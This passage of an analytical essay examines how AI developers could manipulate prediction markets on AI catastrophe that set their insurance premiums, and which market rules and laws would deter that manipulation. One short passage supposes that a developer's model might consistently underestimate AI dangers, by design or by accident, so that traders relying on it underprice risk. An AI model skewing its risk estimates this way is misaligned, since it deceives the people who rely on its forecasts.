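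In a survey, competitors' exaggerations might offset a developer's understatement. In a market, the competitors would have an advantage, because pushing a price up takes much less capital than pushing it down. Suppose the true risk for developer X is 2%, and a rival buys contracts until the price reaches 3 cents. This raises X's premium by $100 million, but suppose the rival values that increase at only $10 million. The rival expects to lose 1 cent per contract, and tying up 3 cents costs it another 0.15 cents. It can therefore buy up to 870 million contracts, for $26 million, before its expected costs exceed the $10 million benefit.

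To correct that price, someone would have to sell those 870 million contracts and lock up $843 million. The expected profit is about 1%, so a trader who can earn 5% elsewhere would leave the price alone. Developer X would be willing to sell because its premium is at stake, but doing so would cost it about $33 million after its expected trading profit, over three times what the attack costs the rival. Firm-specific prices would therefore probably tend to be too high, and a developer could end up either paying too high a premium or spending heavily to keep it down.

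The rival would also collect $870 million if X had a catastrophe. That is a dangerous incentive for a company whose staff may know a lot about the weaknesses in X's systems.

### A developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt

The break-even figures include the money a developer would lose on its contracts in a catastrophe, but its shareholders may not care about that loss. If the damage went far beyond the $10 billion of cover, the company might be bankrupt anyway, and the collateral it lost would otherwise have gone to its creditors and victims. This "judgment-proof" problem led Trout to propose charging developers in advance.

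For such a firm, the contracts matter only in years without a catastrophe, when it keeps 1 cent on each one. Its expected trading loss of 1 cent per contract therefore becomes a gain of 1 cent. It still pays the 4.95-cent capital cost, so its net cost falls from 5.95 to 3.95 cents per contract, and it breaks even at 2.5 billion contracts instead of 1.7 billion. Counter-traders would need $25 million rather than $17 million.

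If capital cost nothing, counter-traders couldn't stop the developer from pushing the price down at all, because its shareholders would profit from every contract it sold. Full collateral is especially important with a seller like this because it ensures that the exchange can pay the counter-traders after the seller has failed. Without that assurance, they would have little reason to buy.

### Would selling make a developer more careful?

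A developer that has sold catastrophe contracts has an extra reason to prevent a catastrophe, which might partly offset the harm from its manipulation.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models traders who help decide the outcome they are betting on. Alice and Bob each receive a private clue. Alice trades first, Bob may then get a chance to trade, and afterwards each votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. If Alice has pushed the price down, she earns more by voting 0, however Bob votes. By the same logic, a developer that has pushed down the price of catastrophe does best, other things equal, by making a catastrophe less likely.

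However, safety work costs money, unlike votes in the model, so the size of the incentive matters. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If the price were unmanipulated and reflected the improvement, the precaution would save the developer $10 million in premium. If the developer is holding the price at 1 cent with a standing offer, its premium stays the same whether or not it takes the precaution, and it gains only a better chance of winning its bets. That is worth $1.7 million if it has sold 1.68 billion contracts, and $703 in the thin market, where it holds about 703,000.

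The manipulated price therefore replaces a $10 million incentive to take care with one of at most $1.7 million. The new incentive is weaker than the old one whenever manipulation is profitable. The incentive from the premium is proportional to the sum covered, the incentive from the bets is proportional to the number of contracts sold, and manipulation is profitable only when the developer sells fewer contracts than the dollars covered. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has hardly any of the new incentive.

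Chakraborty and Das also find that traders who control the outcome can make the price meaningless. Say the price starts at 50% and the market uses the logarithmic rule with b at $1. Alice pushes the price to 80% and will vote 1. If Bob trades, he can vote 1 as well and move the price to 100%, or vote 0 and move it back to 50%, where the average vote will be. Either choice earns him 22 cents. If Alice pushed the price above 80%, he would earn more by voting against her, so she stops there. She earns 47 cents if he votes 1. Bob's vote doesn't depend on his clue, and the final price correctly predicts an outcome that the two of them have arranged.

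This happens when Bob is likely enough to trade. The fuller model in Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* implies that, under the logarithmic rule, a chance of more than 20% that he trades is enough if Alice has no idea which clue he received. When he is less likely to trade, Alice has to allow for him voting honestly, and her price reveals what she expects.

A few AI developers can't ensure that no catastrophe happens the way Alice and Bob can arrange their votes, because outsiders may misuse a system and no firm fully controls what its competitors build. Developers might find it easier to influence whether anyone *declares* a catastrophe. Chakraborty and Das note that their model resembles Augur, a prediction market where participants can both bet on an outcome and vote on what happened.

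A ruling that no catastrophe occurred is worth $1.68 billion in the market to a developer that has sold 1.68 billion contracts. But if the same ruling decides whether the government pays $10 billion under the developer's insurance policy, the developer would rather have the catastrophe declared. If separate bodies decided the two questions, the developer would not face this conflict, because it could claim its insurance payout from one and tell the other that the contract's conditions had not been met.

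### What if the developer is right?

A developer may also sell because its own tests show the risk is low. If the true chance is 1% and the market price implies 2%, its sales correct the price, and the $100 million it saves would have been an overcharge.

A price-linked premium is useful when the price is too high, because it gives the developer a reason to bring the price down. Ordinary traders may not do so, because selling ties up a lot of money for little profit.

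The developer has almost the same reason to sell when the news is bad as when it is good. If the true chance is 1%, holding the price at 1 cent costs the developer 4.95 cents per contract in capital and nothing in expected trading losses. If the true chance is 2%, the total is 5.95 cents. The dishonest sale costs only a fifth more than the honest one, and both are cheap compared with the $100 million at stake unless buyers appear in large numbers. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a trader can win trust by making a costly trade. That wouldn't work here, because most of the cost is capital, which is the same whatever the developer knows.

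Counter-traders would have to judge the risk themselves. If they could tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, they would buy only when the developer was wrong, and an honest developer could lower the price without selling many contracts. If they couldn't, some would buy from honest developers and lose money, while others would fail to buy from dishonest ones.

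## Would informed traders correct an underpriced AI catastrophe?

If the true risk of a catastrophe is 2%, about $17 million of buying would make it unprofitable for a developer with $10 billion of cover to keep the contract's price at 1 cent. That is small compared with the $18 billion of trades that exchanges handle in a month, but traders would have to be willing to spend it. They would need to be confident that the price was too low, and they would almost certainly lose their money even if they were right.

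### What a buyer can expect

A trader who buys one-year contracts at 1 cent when the risk is 2% doubles her money on average, but she loses all of it 98% of the time. Even if she repeated the bet every year for 34 years, she would have a more than 50% chance of never winning.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, is a common way to decide how much to stake on such a bet. It picks the stake that makes a bettor's wealth grow fastest over many bets, which means maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction f at price q, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. When the true probability is p, the best fraction is

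f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

At a price of 1 cent and a risk of 2%, this is about 1% of her wealth. Traders who think the risk is 2% would need about $1.7 billion in combined wealth to spend $17 million. Cautious bettors often stake half of what the rule recommends, in case they have misjudged the probability, and they would need $3.4 billion.

The rule also limits how much a trader should spend on researching the bet. A trader with $1 million stakes about $10,000 and expects to gain the same amount, but after adjusting for risk, the bet is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed $3,900. If it would cost more than that to find out whether the probability of a catastrophe is really 2%, the research isn't worthwhile. For a fund with $1 billion, the bet is worth $3.9 million, which would pay for a lot of research.

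Even a rich fund can't earn much in a thin market. With an automated market maker whose parameter b is $1 million, traders who move the price from 1 cent back to 2 cents expect to make $3,900 in total. Adding traders doesn't increase this total, because their combined profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026). The reward becomes large only if the developer keeps selling to all buyers at 1 cent.

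### How much money is behind AI-risk questions?

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyses 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. Technology markets attracted $260 million, or 1.1% of the money, across about 4,300 contracts, an average of $60,000 per contract, counting every resale. Questions about AI disasters can account for only part of this, since contracts on AI *products* have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, according to The Information.

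Kalshi listed a contract in December 2024 on whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause AI research or development for safety reasons before 2027. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows $27,258 of trading. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 Polymarket contract on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading at the time and 37% of Polymarket's.

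On Manifold, the question *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* was priced at 5% and had attracted 605 units of play money, worth about $6 at the rate Manifold once charged. Metaculus has similar questions, but forecasters there only receive scores and build a track record, according to the site's reply on Astral Codex Ten.

Some people want to bet on disasters, despite the lack of money in these markets. In 2026 Polymarket offered a contract on the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and people traded nearly $1 million of it within hours, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. Polymarket then removed the market from its website. A trader who planned to hold catastrophe contracts for a year would have to consider that an exchange might remove those markets too.

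### When nobody can collect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, pointed out in a comment on the Manifold question that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everybody. The question in effect covers only the disasters that leave Manifold able to pay. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that a bet can be hard to settle in an extreme dystopia, or even an extreme utopia.

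Buyers who care only about money will leave disasters after which nobody could collect out of the price. If the total risk is 2% and such disasters make up a quarter of it, a contract that pays $1 is worth 1.5 cents to them. The government would then charge $150 million instead of $200 million for $10 billion of cover. Purely as insurance, $150 million is the right price, since the government wouldn't pay any claims after an extinction either. But the premium is also supposed to make developers careful, and they would have no financial reason to prevent the worst quarter of the risk.

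People have proposed several ways around this. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that someone who doubts the world will end could lend money to someone who expects it to. If safe loans pay 5%, the lender would need about 7.1% to offset a 2% chance that nobody survives to repay him. But lenders also charge for inflation and ordinary default, so it would be hard to infer a 2% risk from the interest rate. Another commenter on the blog made a similar objection to inferring the risk from the price of places in a refuge, saying that the price depends on the end of the world "plus a lot of other stuff".

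Another approach is to pay people for agreeing with other forecasters, so that nobody has to wait for the disaster. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) scores each trader against another participant's forecast. With b at $1 million, a trader who raises the estimate from 1% to 2% earns about $3,900 if the other forecast is 2%, but loses $3,100 if it is 1%. A developer that controlled the forecast used for scoring could do more damage than it could in an ordinary market, because honest traders would lose money even when their forecasts were right.

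A contract that pays out if damage reaches $10 billion would avoid most of the problem, because the exchange would still be operating after most disasters of that size.

### Which estimate should a trader believe?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts also put the chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two expert figures gives about 15% by 2031, or roughly 3% a year.

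The estimates are much lower for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Both figures are far below the 5% on Manifold. Manifold's question required fewer deaths, but they had to occur within three months. Perhaps the Manifold price was wrong and nobody wanted to tie up play money for years to correct it.

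Forecasters disagree even when they have time to compare arguments. In 2022 the same institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for a tournament lasting several months. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the experts at 12%.

How catastrophe is defined can affect a trader's estimate as much as opinions about AI do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts. It counted more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause one within five years. If those risks were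 independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher. They surely aren't independent, and damage to democracy wouldn't trigger an insurance payment, but a trader who relied on this survey would buy at almost any price.

People with strong opinions matter a lot because they stake more. The table shows how much money people with different beliefs would need to have in order to spend $17 million at a price of 1 cent while following the Kelly rule.

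| Buyers' estimate of the risk | Share of wealth staked | Total wealth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5% | $3.4 billion |
| 2% | 1% | $1.7 billion |
| 3% | 2% | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | 9% | $0.2 billion |

Someone who trusts the price as much as her own estimate of 2% belongs in the first row. The people in the last row are very worried about AI, and relatively few of them could stop a developer from holding the price down. But they would also buy at 5 cents, so their presence would be little evidence that the price was accurate. The price would depend on how much money they had compared with people who think the danger is negligible.

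Prediction markets are sometimes right when experts are wrong. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, but prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and the bombers were already on their way, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The traders who were right about Iran got paid within days. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that found a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket. Such traders can choose questions that reward their skill this quickly, whereas a contract on an AI catastrophe would make them wait a long time and most likely pay them nothing.

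### The people who know most

Staff at AI companies see test results and security failures before anyone else. Some have already traded on inside information, though the known cases involve products and search data rather than information about dangers.

In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on Polymarket and other prediction markets. It has not named the employee or described the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, reports that OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. There may have been other cases. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* mentions 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one case, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web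 browser, though people outside the company could have placed those bets after hearing rumours.

American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in May 2026. They allege that he used an internal Google tool to bet on markets related to the company's data in late 2025, risking about $2.75 million and making $1.2 million. He had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

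If the allegations are true, one person with good information was willing to risk a sixth of the $17 million needed to defeat a developer. Fortune (2026) reports that some of his bets backed the singer d4vd to be the most searched person of the year when the market price was near zero. These bets weren't long shots for him, however, because he allegedly had the data.

An engineer who sees an alarming test result is in a weaker position. If it convinces her that the risk is 4% when the price is 2 cents, buying would double her money on average. But few people would take that bet, because they would have a 96% chance of losing their money and could also lose their job or face prosecution.

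Companies are also making it harder for informed employees to trade. Katten's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) describes firms that give staff lists of forbidden contracts or require them to ask before trading. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple announced its restrictions in November. Kalshi's contract on a research pause also barred anyone with material inside information from trading. If such rules don't also bind the company, the best-informed seller can still trade but the best-informed buyers, its employees, can't.

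### Waiting ten years

Doubling your money is an excellent return over one year, but over ten years it is only about 7% a year. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere would turn $1 into $1.63 in that time, and would probably want more than the extra 37 cents to take a bet that she loses 98% of the time.

Capital costs keep sellers away even more than buyers. If traders on both sides want 5% a year and the exchange pays no interest, they value a contract with a 2% total risk as follows:

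| Length of contract | Most a buyer will pay | Least a seller will accept |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.9 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Ten years | 1.2 cents | 40 cents |

Between those prices, people who agree that the risk is 2% have no reason to trade. Once the developer stopped selling a one-year contract at 1 cent, these traders would buy until the price reached 1.9 cents, which is close to correct. With a ten-year contract they would stop at 1.2 cents. If other buyers then bid the price up to 20 cents, ordinary traders wouldn't sell enough to bring it back down.

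A buyer could also hope to sell her contracts before the ten years are up. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for predictions about the middle of the century, relies on this, but concedes that nothing ties the price to the truth in the meantime, so noise and sentiment may dominate the price. Somebody who buys an underpriced contract may have to sell it when it is even more underpriced. A developer that kept selling would make this more likely. A government that sets premiums every year could avoid much of this problem by using one-year contracts.

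### Bettors who overpay for long shots

Racetrack bettors have long tended to lose more money on outsiders than on favourites, apparently because they pay too much for a small chance of a large win. If traders also overpaid for contracts on AI catastrophes, the price would start out too high, which would offset some of the effect of a developer's selling.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that each dollar spent on Polymarket contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents on average. If this applied to a contract trading at 2 cents, the event's true chance would be about 1.6%. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss, and it depends on how the contracts are weighted. These contracts lost 6.3% on average when the researchers weighted every contract equally, but gained 4.1% when they grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in an election, and weighted every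 group equally.

The difference arises partly because long shots did worse in groups with many contracts. A catastrophe contract might well be listed on its own, so the last figure is probably the most relevant, and it shows no sign that buyers overpaid. The figures also exclude markets that had not yet settled, which would include most contracts on distant risks.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on each day's highest temperature. Unlikely temperatures were overpriced mainly when settlement was far off. In the last 12 hours, people overpaid for the favourite instead, and by nearly ten times as much. A catastrophe contract spends almost its whole life far from settlement, so this is somewhat reassuring about underpricing, although daily temperature bets are never very far from settlement.

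People who like long shots can protect the premium without knowing anything about AI. Every contract they buy at 1 cent costs the developer as much as one bought by an expert. Some of them buy regularly. The 10% of Polymarket accounts that had most favored long shots in the past made 27% of the following month's low-priced purchases. A developer would have to sell to all of them to keep the price down.

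### Buyers who want protection, and paying people to trade

Insurers might be the best counter-traders because they could profit from the low price without predicting anything. Trout heard that they might charge developers 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover. An insurer that had sold $500 million of this cover could hedge it by spending $5 million on 500 million contracts at 1 cent each. Four such insurers would buy 2 billion contracts, more than the 1.68 billion at which the developer breaks even. The hedge would be incomplete because the contracts pay only if damage reaches $10 billion, and a smaller disaster could still leave the insurer with claims to pay.

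Insurers don't seem to have done this with AI risk by the end of 2026, and bets on other disasters have been tiny compared with the losses. According to an essay in Aeon by Jamie Pietruska, people wagered a little over $1.2 million on the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, which destroyed between $76 billion and $131 billion of property and capital. Even if all those bets had been insurance, they would have covered almost none of the damage.

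AI safety groups have a different reason to buy, since a higher price would raise premiums and encourage developers to take more care. If the risk were 2%, a foundation that spent $17 million on contracts at 1 cent each would have an expected payout of $34 million, though it would probably lose the whole $17 million. But such a group may also want a high price whatever the risk is, in which case it would be manipulating the market too.

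The government could also pay for correction by subsidizing the market. Raising b to about $70 million would make each complete correction from 1 cent to 2 worth $274,000 to the traders who made it. If they restored the price within a day, and the premium depended on the year's average price, the developer would save $274,000 on its premium but expect to lose slightly more than that on its trades, so it would have no reason to try again. If nobody corrected the price, b would need to be $2.6 billion. With b at $70 million, the subsidy would cost about $7 million a year on average, but the operator could lose about $270 million in a year with a catastrophe.

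Polymarket already rewards some traders for leaving orders open for others to accept, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe mention. An exchange that did this for a catastrophe contract would have to be careful about which orders it rewarded, because a developer that held the price down with a large standing offer to sell might otherwise collect the reward.

### AI traders

Much of the price distortion on Manifold may have lasted because nobody was looking, and a trader with $1 million can't justify spending more than $3,900 to investigate a catastrophe contract. AI systems could help with both problems by watching every market constantly and doing research for a few dollars.

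Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six AI models $10,000 each of real money to trade. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, each model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, where they chose from a fixed list of markets. On Polymarket, where they could look for their own opportunities and traded for only the last month, they lost 1.1% on average. Models that did more research didn't do better. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are weak evidence of what AI traders can do at the end of 2026.

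In February 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters within a few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the summary of the panel's views left out much of the nuance, and that people and AI will forecast best together. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

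Better forecasters could also help with the lack of data. It takes roughly 800 independent questions to show, with odds of 20 to 1, that a forecaster who says 2% is right and one who says 1% is wrong. A person would struggle to answer that many questions about rare events, but an AI system could do it in a day and then wait for the results. A good record would give traders more reason to trust the system's estimate for an AI catastrophe, although skill at forecasting earthquakes and bankruptcies might not carry over.

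Many AI traders may amount to only a few independent opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on 50 questions. The copies were wrong 44% of the time on average, and often all ten were right or all ten were wrong. By a standard formula, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

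AI developers also build the models that traders may use to price catastrophe contracts. If a company's model consistently underestimated the dangers of AI, whether by design or by accident, traders who relied on it would be slow to buy when the price was too low. The company could then get a lower premium without selling any contracts.

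## Which market rules and laws would deter manipulation?

Developers will want a low price whenever their premium depends on it, but the government can deter manipulation by changing how it calculates the premium from the price and by restricting who trades. Most of these safeguards also delay good information or hinder the traders who would correct a false price.

### Averaging the price and paying for depth

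Averaging the price over months forces a developer to keep pushing it down. A larger subsidy raises the automated market maker's parameter b, which makes each push more expensive. The table shows the effect of both measures on the earlier example, in which a developer pushes the price from a correct 2 cents down to 1 cent, with $10 billion of cover and a 5% cost of capital.

| Premium depends on | What other traders do | Premium saved | Cost with b at $1 million | Cost with b at $70 million | b at which pushing stops paying |
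|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day's price | Nothing | $100 million | $95 | $6,650 | $1 trillion |
| The year's average | Nothing | $100 million | $38,600 | $2.7 million | $2.6 billion |
| The year's average | Undo a quarter of the push each week | $88 million | $424,000 | $30 million | $207 million |
| The year's average | Undo the whole push each night | $100 million | $7.8 million | $543 million | $13 million |

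If no other traders correct the price, manipulating it costs the developer only $2.7 million, even with averaging and a b of $70 million. If other traders restore the price every night and the developer has to push it down again every morning, a b of $13 million is enough to make the scheme unprofitable. That would cost the operator about $1.3 million a year on average, and up to $51 million in a year with a catastrophe. If other traders are as slow as those on Manifold, b has to be $207 million to make the scheme unprofitable, which would cost the operator about $20 million a year on average and could cost $810 million in a year with a catastrophe. A bigger subsidy might also make other traders respond faster, but nobody has tested this.

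Averaging delays the premium's response to a change in risk. Suppose last year's average price sets this year's premium, and the risk doubles to 4% on January 1. The developer then pays $200 million for cover that should cost $400 million. The government could instead send the bill at the end of the year, based on the average price while the cover was in force. It would need a deposit from the developer, who might go bankrupt before paying.

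The best evidence for settling on an average price comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* identifies 921 accounts as likely manipulators in the 79 days before Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average. They made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods. In an equally long period after the switch, the same accounts made $8,000. The paper reports no sign that they adapted by spreading their orders over the 60 seconds.

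Some of that fall in profits would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose accounts that had made money earlier. The Bitcoin traders also had much less to gain than a developer would. Making it six times as expensive to push the price can ruin a scheme with a small profit margin, but a developer in a thinly traded market would still profit because it saves thousands of dollars for every dollar it spends.

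### What regulators did after LIBOR

Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. A 2012 British government review recommended that banks base their answers on real transactions where they could, and that LIBOR drop the currencies and loan periods in which banks did little lending. It also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's answers, to give banks less reason to understate their borrowing costs to look healthy.

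American regulators later moved the market to a different rate, SOFR, and the panel of banks stopped submitting dollar LIBOR rates in 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR from more than $1 trillion a day of overnight loans backed by government bonds. It uses a median weighted by loan size, so a few loans at unusual rates have almost no effect. Many borrowers also pay an average of SOFR over 30 or 90 days. In 2015, after traders at several banks had colluded to move a major currency benchmark, its operator made a similar change by collecting prices over five minutes instead of one.

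Much of SOFR's protection comes from the volume of lending behind it, and a catastrophe contract would have nothing comparable. The idea of dropping thinly traded rates would be easier to copy. If too few independent traders held catastrophe contracts in a given month, the formula could use an expert estimate instead of the market price.

Weighting prices by trading volume would be riskier in a thin market, because a developer could trade with its own proxies at a low price to make that price count for more. The economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak proved that the volume-weighted average is the best unbiased linear formula if a benchmark's operator can't stop traders from splitting up their orders. But their result is about how to weight real trades. Where fake trades are cheap, an average that gives every hour equal weight seems safer.

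### Using more than the last trade

The premium formula could also use standing bids and offers, which stayed informative in Deck and colleagues' laboratory markets when trades did not. For example, it could use the average price of buying 50 million contracts at once. Suppose a developer offers to sell 10 million contracts at 1 cent, and everyone else asks 2 cents. The last trade might be at 1 cent, but buying 50 million contracts would cost an average of 1.8 cents each. To bring this average down to 1 cent, the developer would have to offer 50 million contracts at that price and risk selling all of them.

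A trader who posted offers to move the price, then cancelled them whenever buyers approached, would avoid the risk of having to sell. American law bans this practice, called spoofing, but the exchange would have to notice it. Calculating the price only from offers that had stood for an hour or more would make spoofing harder, but it would also exclude offers from honest traders who update them often.

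The market price could also be combined with an estimate that developers can't change by trading. If the price and an expert panel's estimate each get half the weight, a one-cent push costs a developer just as much but saves $50 million instead of $100 million. Taking the median of several estimates gives more protection than averaging. Suppose one exchange's price implies 2%, another's implies 2.2% and the panel estimates 3%. The median is 2.2%, and it stays there if a developer pushes the first exchange's price down to 0.5%. But if traders carry the low price over to the second exchange, the median falls too. Replacing one of the exchanges with a second panel would therefore be more secure.

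Trout expected developers' staff on a panel to underreport the danger, even under a scoring rule such as the Bayesian Truth Serum. A panel without these staff would know less, and outside experts disagree so much that the choice of panel could matter more than any manipulation. Panel members might also copy the market price. The government could limit these problems by using the panel only as a check. If the market price stayed below half the panel's estimate for a month, the government would investigate the trading before using the price.

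### Limits on premiums and positions

The government could limit how much the premium changes in a year. With a limit of 10%, a developer that pushed the price from 2 cents to 1 cent would save $20 million in the first year instead of $100 million, and would need seven years to halve its premium. But a developer that really had halved its risk would still pay $180 million in the first year for cover worth $100 million, and one whose risk had doubled would pay only $220 million for cover worth $400 million. The limit would also weaken the incentive to be careful, which was the main reason for charging by risk.

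A position limit, which caps how many contracts one trader can hold, can help counter-traders if there are many of them and few manipulators. Suppose the limit is 10 million contracts. A developer selling at 1 cent would reach the limit after counter-traders had spent $100,000. To sell the 1.68 billion contracts in the earlier break-even example, the developer would need 168 accounts that the exchange believed were independent.

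The limit applies to counter-traders too. A fund that knew the risk was 2% could spend only $100,000 at a price of 1 cent and would expect a profit of about $100,000, so it wouldn't pay $1 million for research that it might have funded without the limit. A position limit also does little in a thin market with an automated market maker. With b at $1 million, a developer needs only about 703,000 contracts to halve the price. Even under a limit of 70,000 contracts, it could push the price to 1.87 cents and save $13 million.

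A limit that applied only to selling would still let counter-traders buy as much as they liked. But it would also let rivals push a developer's price up, which already costs less than pushing it down.

### Should developers be allowed to trade?

The government could bar developers from the market. A ban would have to cover subsidiaries and anyone who trades on a developer's behalf, and it would still miss others who benefit from the developer's profits. A fund that owns 5% of a developer gains about $5 million when the premium falls by $100 million. In a thin market where nobody trades to correct the price, the fund could cause that fall for less than $40,000 without the developer asking it to.

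Barring developers from trading also removes the sellers with the strongest reason to correct a price that is too high. A developer facing a premium of several hundred million dollars would need another way to contest the price, such as showing its safety tests to government inspectors.

A milder rule would let developers trade but make them publish their positions. This would remove the uncertainty about who has a stake in the price, which Chen and colleagues found damaging. An honest developer would still struggle to convince anyone, but counter-traders could use the published positions to judge when an unusually low price was worth investigating. Developers would need to publish quickly, because a report three months late would be useless to counter-traders.

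### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act covers event contracts, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it. The agency's Rule 180.1 bans fraud and deceptive schemes, including the misuse of confidential information by someone who owes a duty to its source, as the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains. The rule covers reckless as well as deliberate deception. A developer that published misleading test results to lower the price could break it, and so could an engineer who used her employer's secrets to bet. The employer probably wouldn't break it just by trading on those secrets, because they are its own.

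A developer that only sells contracts hasn't lied to anyone, so the CFTC might have to rely on the Commodity Exchange Act's separate ban on price manipulation. To prove a violation, it traditionally has to show that the developer could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the developer caused the artificial price and specifically intended to do so.

The CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW because of these requirements. In 2011, DRW placed bids in an interest rate future shortly before the exchange calculated its daily settlement price. Because the future was thinly traded, the exchange used the bids to set that price, which raised the value of DRW's position. In 2018 a federal judge ruled for DRW, which had believed that the contract was worth more than it was bidding and had been willing to trade at those prices. He held that a trader must intend to make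 a price artificial, not just to affect it.

A developer that believes a catastrophe is very unlikely would have much the same defence. It would also be difficult to show that a price of 1 cent was artificial, because nobody can say with confidence what the right price was.

A case against the food company Kraft is closer to the developer's situation, because Kraft's alleged motive lay outside the futures market. The CFTC claimed in 2015 that Kraft had bought $90 million of wheat futures it didn't intend to use, to lower the price of the physical wheat it needed. The judge let the case go ahead, but it ended in a $16 million settlement, so no court decided whether Kraft had manipulated the price.

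The CFTC can fine a manipulator three times its gain. If a developer would save $100 million by manipulating a market, a $300 million fine would deter it only if the developer thinks the chance of having to pay is more than one in three.

The government could make a ban on trading part of the developer's insurance policy. It would then have to prove only that the developer had traded, not that it intended to manipulate the price. If the developer had signed a statement falsely denying that it had traded, the government might also be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages on those who knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government. A surcharge on the premium would be a better punishment than cancelling the cover, because cancellation could leave the victims of a catastrophe without compensation.

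### Could an exchange list a catastrophe contract?

An American exchange can list a new event contract without prior approval by certifying to the CFTC that the contract follows the rules. Trading can begin the next business day. One rule is that the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC issued an advisory on this standard in 2026 (Katten, *Game Plan or Game Changer*). Commenting on the CFTC's proposals on behalf of trading firms, PTG (2026) argued that any review should start with whether a contract's design resists manipulation, and that settlement should be based on objective, verifiable data.

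A catastrophe contract could meet the second request by naming an official body to measure the damage. The first would be harder to meet if a few rich companies could save $100 million by moving the price of a thinly traded contract. If the CFTC's staff doubted the exchange's certification, the agency could suspend the listing while it investigated whether the certification was false.

The Act also lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. On December 4, 2026, the agency approved a final rule on how it will decide. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency will weigh a contract's value for hedging and forecasting against risks such as manipulation, unclear settlement and insider trading. It expects to reject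 the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. A review must begin within ten days of listing and normally lasts 90 days. If the agency issues no order by then, the contract can stay listed. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, which will be early 2027 at the soonest.

An AI catastrophe could involve terrorism or war, though it need not. In the June proposal that led to the rule, the CFTC said that a broadly worded contract counts as involving terrorism or war if either could trigger a payout. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date would count as involving assassination, unless its terms limited payouts to peaceful departures and natural death. The proposal also treated destructive, politically motivated cyberattacks as terrorism. Under this reading, the CFTC could review a contract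 on "at least $10 billion of damage caused by an AI system".

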